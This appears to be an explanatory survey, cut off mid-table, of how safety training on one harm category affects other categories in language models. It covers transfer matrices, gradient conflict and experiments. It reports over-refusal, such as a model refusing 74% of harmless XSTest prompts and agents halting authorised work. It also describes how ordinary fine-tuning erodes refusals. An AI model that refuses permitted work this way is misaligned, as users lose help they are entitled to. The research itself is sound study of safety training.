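# How Adding Safety Training Data for One Type of Harm Affects Other Types

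## Harm categories, safety data and how transfer is measured

A large language model trained only to follow instructions will help with most requests, including harmful ones. Developers therefore train it further on examples of harmful requests and the responses it should give. They usually sort these examples by type of harm, and seldom have the same number for each type. For example, a developer worried about hacking may double the cyber examples and leave the rest unchanged. But all the examples adjust the same parameters, so training on hacking can also change how the model answers questions about poisons or bullying. It may become safer or less safe on those topics, and it may also start to refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

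### Harm categories

A harm category is a class of harmful request or action, such as cyber misuse, biological misuse, harassment or misinformation. No single list of categories is generally accepted. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 for an industry-standard test from the MLCommons consortium, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation and hate. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) uses 11, and *HarmProfile* (2026) uses 15 with 57 subcategories. The automatically generated list in *SafetyFlow* (2025) has 51 categories and 265 subcategories.

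Whether an effect counts as crossing from one category to another depends on how the harms are categorized. *HarmProfile* separates hate and discrimination from harassment and defamation, while *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* puts harassment and discrimination together. If training a model to refuse racist abuse also made it refuse to help bully a colleague, that would be an effect on another category under the first list, but an effect within the same category under the second. AILuminate has no separate category for cyber misuse, so its results would not show an effect on cyber misuse separately.

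Combining datasets can blur the categories further. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, maps the labels of several older datasets onto the MLCommons list, and for one dataset it puts both misinformation and illegal activities under "Others (harm)". *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps whole source categories onto eight broader ones, so each prompt gets its new label from its old category without being annotated again.

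### Safety data

Safety data are training examples that show a refusal or another safe response to a harmful request or situation. The simplest kind pairs a request with a refusal. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes such pairs for 11 harm categories. In one pair, the user asks how to make counterfeit money at home, and the reply declines and recommends legal methods. The safety mixture is the whole collection of safety data, described by how much of it falls in each harm category.

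Refusals work poorly when the same information has both good and bad uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training. It supplied detailed figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. OpenAI's newer method uses examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless requests, high-level guidance without operational detail where the subject is restricted, and otherwise a refusal with a reason and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move away from bare refusals and towards explanations and safer alternatives.

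Safety data for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a file system, have to show actions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) makes refusal one of the actions the agent can choose at each step, alongside calling a tool or giving an answer. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a usable refusal example is one in which the agent ends the task with a message and does nothing else. But often the user's goal is harmless and the danger is in the environment, such as a fake login page. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds examples of safe continuation, in which the agent avoids the hazard and finishes the job. It reserves refusals for harmful goals and for tasks with no safe route.

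Safety and instruction-following examples together make up only 0.1% of the training data for *Fara-1.5* (2026), a family of computer-use agents. Some of the refusal examples pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, so the right response is to decline. These examples train refusal but don't belong to any harm category, because they teach the agent to stop when a task is impossible.

### How the examples enter training

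Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a request with an example answer and adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

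The rule for scoring answers during training can matter as much as the choice of examples. Yuan and colleagues score each answer for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiply the two scores. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and an unhelpful refusal scores low even if it is perfectly safe. Training on the same requests would push the model harder towards refusal if the reward depended only on whether it refused when it should have. Two developers using the same mix of safety data could therefore see different effects on neighbouring harm categories.

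Models are usually trained in stages, and a later stage can weaken what a model learned in an earlier one. A common precaution is replay, which mixes examples from earlier stages into the later one.

### Harm rate and false refusal rate

The harm rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of their models 240 harmful requests, had another language model label each answer harmful or safe, and averaged the results over five rounds. They started with a helpful-only model, which was trained to follow instructions but had no safety data, and its harm rate was 92.1%.

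A model can have a low harm rate without a high refusal rate, because it can answer part of a request safely. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers both ways and found that models complied more often than they produced harmful content. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on.

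Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, and the false refusal rate is how often this happens. Researchers usually measure this rate with borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used test set, contains 250 of these prompts.

### The transfer matrix and the recovered share

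With a harm rate for each category, one can write down the effect of each kind of safety data on every category in a transfer matrix. Take a safety mixture M, add a fixed amount of data for category i, and train again from the same starting model. The cell in row i and column j is

The transfer from harm category i to harm category j, written T(i, j), is the harm rate in j after training on the training set M plus the safety data for i, minus the harm rate in j after training on M alone. A negative value means that the harm rate in j was lower with the data for i than without it.

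The diagonal cells show how safety data for each category affect the harm rate in that same category. Off the diagonal, a negative number indicates transfer, where safety data from one category reduce harmful behaviour in another. A positive number indicates interference, where the harm rate rises even though all the other data stayed in place. The matrix need not be symmetrical, since cyber data may help with biology more than the reverse. Every cell also depends on the starting mixture and on how much data the experimenter added. For example, a hundred more examples may have a large effect on a model trained on three hundred but none on one trained on a million.

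A full matrix is expensive. For the 12 AILuminate categories it would take 13 training runs to fill 144 cells, before any repeats to check for chance. Many researchers instead compare narrow training, on one harm category, with broad training, on a representative spread. The usual question is then how much of the benefit of broad training the narrow kind achieves in a category it left out:

recovered share = (untrained harm rate − narrow harm rate) / (untrained harm rate − broad harm rate).

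A share of 0 means that narrow training did not reduce the category's harm rate, and a share of 1 means that it reduced the rate as much as broad training did. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. In one comparison by Del Pinal and colleagues, safety data on illegal activities alone cut the harm rate for misinformation from 90.7% to 15.2%. Broad data cut it to 3.0%, so the recovered share was about 86%, yet the narrow model still gave harmful answers about five times as often as the broad one. Because the share compares each model with a very unsafe starting point, it can make a gap look small even when that gap would matter a good deal in a released product.

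### Adding data and swapping data

An experimenter can increase the data for one category by adding examples and leaving the rest unchanged, or by keeping the total fixed and removing examples from other categories. The transfer matrix assumes the first method. The second introduces displacement, which is the loss in one category that results from giving part of its share of the data to another.

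Suppose a developer starts with 100 safety examples each for cyber misuse, biological misuse and harassment. One new training run adds 100 cyber examples, bringing the total to 400. Another also uses 200 cyber examples but keeps the total at 300 by removing 50 examples each from biological misuse and harassment.

| Invented run | Examples (cyber / biology / harassment) | Cyber harm rate | Biology harm rate | Harassment harm rate |
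|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 100 / 100 / 100 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Cyber data added | 200 / 100 / 100 | 8% | 12% | 5% |
| Cyber data swapped in | 200 / 50 / 50 | 8% | 19% | 9% |

In the addition, the harm rate changed by −12 percentage points for cyber requests, −3 for biology and 0 for harassment, and these figures form the cyber row of the transfer matrix. In the swap, the biology harm rate rose by 4 points. Both runs contain 200 cyber examples, but the swap has fewer biology and harassment examples, and its biology harm rate is 7 points higher than the addition's. The 4-point rise is therefore a transfer of −3 plus a displacement of +7, although the swap alone could suggest that cyber training interferes with biological safety. For harassment, the transfer is 0 and the displacement is +4.

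Both designs are useful. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know the result of the swap, because that is the model it will get, but a swap alone cannot show interference. Additions also have a weakness, because the larger run is longer and a greater share of it is safety training. A comparison run with 100 extra harmless examples would help separate the effect of longer training from that of the cyber content.

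Del Pinal and colleagues trained each of their safety-trained models on 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 of safety. In the narrow runs, 500 examples from one category replaced the broad safety examples. Comparing the narrow and broad models therefore shows the effect of swapping safety data. Comparing a narrow model with the helpful-only starting model comes close to showing the effect of adding safety data where there was none, but the 500 helpfulness examples are added at the same time.

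Apparent transfer can also be due to chance, especially when test sets are small. If the developer in the invented case had tested biology with 100 prompts, the fall from 15% to 12% would be a difference of three answers. The standard error of that difference is about 5 percentage points if the two results are independent, so the apparent transfer could easily be noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. Real test sets are often small. The six categories used by Del Pinal and colleagues have between 18 and 54 prompts each. Sampling five answers per prompt makes the results less variable but does not make the prompts more representative.

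### Measurement traps

Some prompts belong to two categories. A request for help in spreading a lie about a colleague is both harassment and misinformation. If that prompt appears in the training data for one category and the test for the other, the model may only be repeating what it learned. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) raised the possibility of giving each test item several labels. Del Pinal and colleagues instead screened their training data. Two language models checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged 2, which the researchers removed. A similar check of 700 illegal-activity prompts for misinformation flagged none. The researchers checked only these two pairs of categories, which they had chosen in advance. Test labels can also mislead. One of their chemical and biological test prompts asks where to buy party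 drugs, and a model with safety training on illegal activities could refuse it without having learned anything about weapons.

A harm rate that is already near zero has little room to fall. In the invented example, harassment starts at 5%, so it can fall by at most 5 points, and the 0 in that cell may reflect the low starting rate more than the effect of the cyber data. A poor judge can also produce low rates. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found very low rates for image generators in some niche and subjective categories, and suggested that the automatic detectors had seen too few such cases to recognise them. Starting from a helpful-only model leaves more room for harm rates to fall, but the result may not carry over to a model with extensive safety training.

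Training can also damage a model's ability to write, and judges score incoherent output unreliably. The judge used by Del Pinal and colleagues is instructed to count any answer that does not assist with the request as safe, so it would count nonsense as safe. Judges can also wrongly mark broken output as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained small models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, which tends to be high when the text is incoherent. They also found that the same training made one model look safer on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Cells of a transfer matrix are comparable only if the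 same judge scored them, and all cells in a column need the same test prompts.

General refusal is the most serious measurement problem because it can look like success across a whole row of the matrix. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general harm tests, none of them about political persuasion in particular, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the gain may come from the model now refusing almost anything suspicious, which can't be distinguished from a better grasp of what is harmful using harm rates alone.

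Studies should therefore report a false refusal rate with each harm rate, preferably for the same category. López-Ávila and colleagues also built 1,539 pairs of political prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants. One of their models refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts and 32.94% of the harmless ones. A model that refused indiscriminately would refuse both kinds at about the same rate, so the gap between the two rates measures how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones more directly than either rate alone.

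Agents need an even finer test, because an agent can avoid harm by refusing, by working around the danger or by failing at the task for unrelated reasons. Kang and colleagues report an attack-avoidance rate that does not distinguish between these. *AgentBoundary* (2026) labels an agent's reasoning steps for its training data as safe and proper, unsafe, or safe but over-refusing. An agent is over-refusing if, for example, it sees an alarming file name and stops before making a change the user had authorised.

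## Gradient theory of transfer between categories

Gradients, which training computes anyway, indicate whether a small amount of training on one category will help or harm another, and using them takes less compute than measuring a full transfer matrix.

### The first-order result

The loss on a set of examples is low when the model gives high probability to the responses in them. For refusal data, that means the model is likely to refuse as the examples do. Write L_A(θ) for the loss on category A, where θ stands for all the model's parameters. The gradient g_A lists how fast this loss rises as each parameter increases. One training step on A moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

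θ_new = θ − η g_A

Here η is the step size. Now consider the loss on another category, B. If the step is small, the change in L_B is roughly the slope of L_B in each parameter times the distance that parameter moved, added up over all parameters. The slopes are g_B and the distances are −η g_A, so

L_B(θ_new) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. If it is positive, training on A helps B by lowering the loss on B, and if it is negative, the loss on B rises. The approximation leaves out terms in η² and higher powers.

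In a made-up example, a model with two parameters is trained for one step at learning rate η = 0.01 on cyber refusals, whose gradient is (3, 1).

| Loss on | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 1) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber refusals | (3, 1) | 9 + 1 = 10 | −0.10 |
| Biology refusals | (2, 2) | 6 + 2 = 8 | −0.08 |
| Helpful answers to harmless security questions | (−2, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | +0.05 |

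The step makes refusals more likely in both harm categories, but it also makes the model less likely to answer harmless security questions.

Real training batches mix several kinds of examples, and their gradients add up. If the step also includes the harmless security answers, the combined gradient is (1, 2). The cyber loss falls by 0.05 and the biology loss by 0.06, while the loss on harmless answers stays the same. The effect of cyber data therefore depends on what else is in the batch.

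The same arithmetic applies when cyber refusals replace biology refusals in the training data. A step on biology refusals would lower the biology loss by 0.08, because g_B · g_B = 2×2 + 2×2 = 8. A step on cyber refusals lowers it by the same amount, so the replacement causes no displacement here. Displacement occurs when g_A · g_B is smaller than g_B · g_B, which is likely if the two categories have little in common.

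An inner product is the same in either order, so a step on biology refusals would also lower the cyber loss by 0.08. Transfer matrices can still be asymmetric, because harm rates do not change in proportion to losses and because common training algorithms such as AdamW rescale the step for each parameter instead of following the gradient exactly.

### Why refusals in different categories overlap

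A language model generates one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The gradient for each token is computed from an error, the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the token in the example. Suppose the cyber and biology examples both begin "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model that does not yet refuse gives "I" too little probability in both cases, so the two errors are similar.

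For the output-layer weights, the inner product of two single-token gradients is the similarity of the prediction errors multiplied by the similarity of the model's internal states for the two prompts. Identical refusals make the first factor large and positive whatever the topic, so the harm category affects the product mainly through the internal states.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested the effect of wording by varying the first token of refusals while keeping the same 80 harmful prompts. The refusals had originally all begun with "I". With more varied openings, the gradients had a higher stable rank, a measure of how many directions they spread over. Since the prompts stayed the same, the change must come from the wording. The experiment covered only the first token and did not compare harm categories.

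Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, computed a separate gradient for each training example in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients for refusals of harmful prompts were similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions, while those for helpful answers were more scattered. One reason they give is that refusals are repetitive. The harmful prompts came from three public collections that mix several kinds of harm, so the result suggests that gradients from different categories have positive inner products, but the researchers did not separate the categories to test this.

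*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports similar results for three newer models. The ten strongest directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the squared size of the safety gradient, compared with 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. The main directions from a single refusal example also overlapped by more than 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those from a full batch. Text length may explain part of the difference from mathematics and code. Each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so short prompts with short refusals can produce fewer directions than long worked solutions.

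If shared wording produces much of the overlap, interference should be more likely between categories whose safe responses differ in form. For example, a developer might train the model to give high-level guidance on cyber questions but refuse biology questions outright. The cyber examples would then make the model less likely to open with "I'm sorry", and some of that change could carry over to biology. This is a prediction from the theory, not an experimental finding.

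### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

The overlap becomes a problem when the other prompt is harmless. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, analysed this case by splitting the first-order effect into three parts. When the model trains on prompt x with response y, its log-probabilities for the first token after another prompt x′ change by about

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

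G is the error on the training example. K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that alters the model's token scores for x also alters its scores for x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

K depends on the model and the two prompts but not on the response in the training example. A large K is useful when the model should refuse both prompts, as with a cyber request and a biology request, but does damage when it should refuse only one, as with a cyber request and a harmless security question.

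Lu and colleagues reduced K to a single number, its overall size divided by the size of the kernel of x′ with itself. They tracked this number during safety training for 25 toxic prompts, 25 seemingly toxic but harmless ones, and 25 normal ones. It stayed high and nearly constant between the toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, so training on refusals did not teach the model to separate the two groups. They show the kernel values only as graphs. They also tracked the probability of refusal. In the early and middle phases of training the smallest model, it reached about 10% for a question about how hurricanes form.

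They then tried to weaken the link before safety training began. A short contrastive stage trained the model to represent toxic and seemingly toxic prompts differently, which substantially reduced the kernel value between them. After that, they ran the same safety training as before, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts.

| Model | Safe responses to toxic prompts, without → with contrastive stage | False refusal rate on XSTest | False refusal rate on OR-Bench |
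|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 27% → 2% | 28% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 34% → 7% | 66% → 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 21% → 7% | 41% → 15% |

The XSTest figures overstate the method's benefit because the contrastive stage used the same prompts. The false refusal rate also fell on OR-Bench, a fairer test with a larger set of automatically generated borderline prompts. The rate of safe responses to toxic prompts fell by at most two percentage points, and it rose for the smallest model. The results support the idea that similarity between prompts causes refusals to spread, although the contrastive stage may have changed other things in the model besides the kernel.

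The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. Lu and colleagues claim to prove that pushing the representations of two prompts apart lowers an upper bound on K. But in one step they infer a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≥ c, which does not follow. The kernel number also has no sign, so it measures how strongly two prompts are linked but not whether training on one helps the other. It was higher between seemingly toxic and normal prompts than among normal prompts, so a high value is not specific to harmful-sounding topics.

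Chen and colleagues keep the sign by looking at the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. For a harmless prompt, a training step on harmful prompts changes this margin by about

η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful,

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless prompt. The margin moves towards refusal whenever the harmful-prompt gradient has a larger inner product with g_refuse than with g_help. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful-prompt gradients were indeed more similar to the refusal gradients. By this formula, over-refusal can grow even while the loss on harmless answers is falling, if refusals gain probability faster than helpful answers do.

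### Measures of gradient conflict

An inner product grows with the length of the gradients, so researchers usually divide by the lengths to get the cosine:

cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|).

The cosine similarity between two gradients runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the invented example, it is 0.89 between the gradients for cyber and biology refusals, and −0.71 between those for cyber refusals and harmless security answers.

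Most measurements compare the gradients for safety with those for usefulness. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare gradients from safety data with gradients from data a customer might submit for fine-tuning, and count a negative cosine as conflict. The cosine was 0.02 when all the customer's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful and −0.16 when all were. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports mostly negative cosines between safety data and harmless mathematics or code, though the values fluctuate around zero from one training step to the next. Whether harmless data conflict with refusals may therefore depend on the task and the model.

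A single cosine for a whole model can also hide differences between its parts. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate cosine for each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. They combined it with an estimate of how much the head mattered for general knowledge and for refusals to get a conflict score, then ran safety training on only a quarter of the heads at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, training the quarter with the highest scores cut the average on general tests from 76.9 to 54.8, while training the quarter with the lowest scores cut it only to 73.3 and gave slightly better safety. Because the score includes each head's importance, the difference can't be attributed to gradient conflict alone.

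*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares gradients from 400 aligned and 400 misaligned coding examples. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) corrects for conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness during training.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the cosine between the gradients of two harm categories, such as cyber refusals and biology refusals. The closest evidence is about the model's internal states. For each category, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Different samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with cosines typically 0.95 or higher, while cosines between categories were lower.

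Measuring the gradients would take little compute. Averaging the gradients within each of the 12 AILuminate categories would give all 66 pairwise cosines without new training runs. A researcher would have to vary the wording of the refusals, since identical refusals could produce high cosines on their own.

### A test with low-conflict data

If gradient conflict is what destroys safety, then training on examples without that conflict should leave refusals intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it that had extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the original model had a harm rate of 6.2% and the other two had 0%.

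The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They picked the examples at random or used one of two methods to find those with the least conflict. One method, gradient ranking, selects the examples whose gradients are least similar to the gradient from harmful training data. The other reverses an existing procedure for finding harmless examples that damage safety.

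| Starting model | Harm rate, random examples | Harm rate, gradient ranking | Harm rate, other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict lowered the harm rate in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points, and raised it by 7 points in the other. But every model still gave harmful answers to more than half the requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety is lost but isn't necessary for the loss.

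The design does not fully support that conclusion. An example can be unlike harmful training data and still have a negative inner product with refusals, so some conflict may have remained. The researchers also chose the examples before training, and gradients change as the model changes. Training took 25 steps, with batches of 20 and five passes through the data, and conflict could have developed during those steps.

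*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* got much better results by correcting for conflict at every step. Whenever the inner product between the fine-tuning gradient and the gradient of a single refusal example was negative, the method removed the part of the update along the main safety directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harm rate of 95.5% without the correction and 1.9% with it, close to the 1.5% it had before fine-tuning. This suggests that conflict matters more than the result from Guo and colleagues implies. However, the method protects several directions at once, which is more than the first-order result requires. Both experiments test how other fine-tuning affects safety in general, so neither shows whether one harm category interferes with another.

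### Finite steps, curvature and saturation

The first-order result assumes that slopes stay the same during a step. Including their change adds a second term:

change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_A · H_B g_A).

H_B is the curvature of L_B, or how the slopes of L_B change as the parameters move. Suppose that in the invented example the biology loss has a curvature of 200 along the first parameter and none elsewhere. The second term is then ½ × 0.0001 × 200 × 9 = 0.09, so the biology loss rises by 0.01 instead of falling by 0.08. With half the step size, it falls by about 0.02. The sign of the inner product is therefore reliable for predicting whether the loss rises or falls only when the step is small enough. Real training also takes many steps, such as the roughly 500 that Lu and colleagues used in safety training for their smallest model.

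Curvature matters most for a model that already refuses well. Guo and colleagues measure the loss of safety as the difference between a model's current responses to harmful prompts and those of the safety-trained model it started from. That difference starts at zero and cannot go below zero, so its gradient at the start is also zero. The first-order result therefore predicts no damage from any training data, and any damage that does occur must come from curvature and higher-order terms.

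The researchers found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples increased the sharpest curvature for refusals 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They think this is why refusals break so easily. But they measured the increase by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, so it could be a result of the lost safety as well as a cause.

The harm rate also depends on how a developer applies the updates. For the model with 256 extra safety examples, fine-tuning all the parameters on 100 harmless examples raised the harm rate from 0% to 85.7%. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, raised it to only 24.5% on the same amount of data, although the rate reached 58.8% with 5,000 examples. Predicting such differences from the conflict between two datasets also requires information about the size and form of the updates.

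Saturation also limits the theory. If the model gives the correct first token a probability of 50%, the error on that token is 0.5. At 99%, the error is 0.01 and the gradient is much smaller. Once the model refuses cyber requests confidently, more examples of the same kind add little to cyber safety or to other categories. The first few examples can have a large effect. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring its harm rate back to 0%. A useful forecast therefore needs gradients from the model that will receive the new data.

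Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not give the harm rate, because a small fall in the loss can change many answers if the model was close to refusing, or none if it was far from refusing. Lu and colleagues found that the probability of refusing a harmless prompt could rise during training while the model still answered it.

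## Experiments that train on some harm categories and test on others

Gradients predict only the effect of a small training step. To test transfer directly, researchers would train a model on safety data from some harm categories and measure its harm rate in others. For text, the closest experiment is by Del Pinal and colleagues, whose models were used for several of the worked figures above. Other researchers have run related experiments on models that read images, on harms specific to one culture, and on how to divide a small number of safety examples among categories.

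### Training on harassment or illegal acts alone

Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on Alpaca to make it helpful-only. They then wrote four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles for the model to follow. Three are based on consequentialism (acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes), deontology (certain acts are forbidden whatever the outcome), and virtue ethics (people should act as good character requires). Under the fourth, called Subordinate, the model should serve ends that humans set.

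To produce the safety data, the helpful-only model first answered a harmful prompt. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, then criticised the answer using one constitution and rewrote it. After three rounds, the last version became the training response. The researchers wanted a critic with little safety training because one with a lot might have shifted the responses toward the values it was trained on. In the published example, a user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four final responses decline to help, but for different reasons. The consequentialist response warns about damage to the team, while the deontological one appeals to the co-worker's dignity.

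For each of the four constitutions, the researchers trained one model on a broad spread of harms, one on harassment only and one on illegal acts only, for a total of 12. They kept a tenth of each model's 1,000 examples out of training as a check. The harmful prompts were the same under all four constitutions, so only the responses differed.

The researchers took the 240 test prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They left out its copyright prompts because even the broad models did badly on them. Each group of three figures in the table gives the percentage harm rate after broad, harassment-only and illegal-only training, in that order.

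| Test category (prompts) | No safety data | Virtue ethics | Consequentialist | Deontological | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6 | 8.6 / 44.3 / 8.1 | 13.8 / 31.9 / 8.6 | 7.6 / 36.7 / 4.8 | 10.5 / 44.3 / 14.3 |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2 | 5.8 / 37.3 / 13.8 | 12.3 / 24.2 / 15.4 | 11.9 / 29.6 / 10.4 | 19.6 / 38.8 / 21.9 |
| Harassment (21) | 85.7 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 2.9 / 10.5 | 1.0 / 3.8 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 17.1 / 20.0 |
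| Illegal acts (53) | 93.2 | 2.6 / 17.4 / 7.2 | 4.9 / 12.5 / 8.3 | 7.2 / 13.2 / 9.8 | 12.1 / 22.3 / 13.6 |
| Misinformation (54) | 90.7 | 4.1 / 9.3 / 13.3 | 5.2 / 18.9 / 24.4 | 3.0 / 26.7 / 15.2 | 24.1 / 51.9 / 28.9 |
| Other harms (18) | 95.6 | 1.1 / 2.2 / 6.7 | 1.1 / 5.6 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 10.0 / 11.1 | 8.9 / 20.0 / 12.2 |
| All (240) | 92.1 | 4.4 / 22.0 / 9.5 | 7.8 / 18.5 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 22.8 / 10.2 | 15.8 / 35.8 / 19.4 |

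Narrow safety data transferred widely in this experiment. Every narrow model was safer than the helpful-only model in every category. The smallest improvement was 39 percentage points, for the harassment-only Subordinate model on misinformation.

Broad training usually worked better still. In 41 of the table's 48 comparisons, the broad model had a lower harm rate than the narrow model with the same constitution. This was true for illegal acts under all four constitutions, even though the illegal-only model had many more relevant examples, but the margins were only 1.5 to 4.6 points on 53 prompts. This fits the saturation effect described earlier.

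The recovered shares for the virtue-ethics models show where narrow training fell short.

| Test category | Recovered share, harassment-only | Recovered share, illegal-only |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 60% | 101% |
| Cybercrime | 62% | 90% |
| Harassment | 100% | 101% |
| Illegal acts | 84% | 95% |
| Misinformation | 94% | 89% |
| Other harms | 99% | 94% |

Harassment data improved safety least on chemical, biological and cyber requests, which are more technical than requests to bully or deceive someone. On chemical and biological requests, the harassment-only model still gave harmful answers 44.3% of the time, about five times as often as the broad model. A developer who replaced a broad safety mixture with harassment data alone would lose the most protection against the requests that could cause the greatest harm.

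The illegal-only figure of 101% may overstate how fully the training transferred to chemical and biological harm, because the two categories overlap. Making banned drugs or poisons is itself a crime, and the researchers screened the illegal-only data for misinformation alone, so some of the training prompts may have covered the same topics as the test.

The two screened pairs give cleaner figures. For models trained on harassment and tested on chemical and biological harm, the recovered share was 60% to 78%, depending on the constitution. For models trained on illegal acts and tested on misinformation, it was 78% to 93%. The Subordinate model had the 93% share, but it still gave harmful answers to 28.9% of the misinformation prompts. Its share is high because the broad Subordinate model also did badly, giving harmful answers to 24.1% of them.

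### How far the harm rates can be trusted

Del Pinal and colleagues' significance tests treat the five answers to each prompt as independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the tests overstate the evidence. Counting prompts instead of answers gives the 44.3% for chemical and biological harm a standard error of about 8 points, which is far too small to explain the fall from 97.6%.

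It does matter for comparisons between constitutions, which were the researchers' main interest. They argue that a developer should choose a constitution partly by how well it carries over to situations missing from the training data, because the ranking changes. For example, the virtue-ethics model was the safest of the broad models, but the consequentialist model was the safest after harassment-only training. However, the consequentialist model led by only 3.5 points on 240 prompts, with a standard error of up to about 4 points, and each model was trained only once. Repeating the training could easily change the ranking.

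The researchers did not report a false refusal rate, so general caution may explain some of the transfer, although the 500 helpfulness examples should have discouraged the models from refusing everything.

There is one hint of general caution. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with 360 statements about ethics, none of which was a harmful request. The helpful-only model gave a clear answer to nearly all of them. The broad Subordinate model avoided a clear answer on 58% to 73% of the statements, depending on which ethical theory the statements expressed. It was also the least safe of the broad models, so avoiding answers did not make it much safer. The two narrow Subordinate models gave clear answers far more often.

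### Dividing a fixed number of safety examples

If broad safety data works better than narrow data, data divided evenly among harm categories might work better still. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. In one condition, the researchers drew the safety examples at random. In another, they used a language model to label the pool by harm category and took the same number from each.

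The researchers also sorted the examples by behaviour. Some show a refusal of a harmful request, some show a safe but cooperative reply to a harmful request, and others involve harmless requests. In a first trial with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They therefore added a third condition that used only refusals of harmful requests, with an equal number per category.

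The scores below are averages over 700 harmful prompts from 14 categories, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without safety examples, the score was 2.37. The margins are the researchers' confidence intervals over repeated draws.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 |
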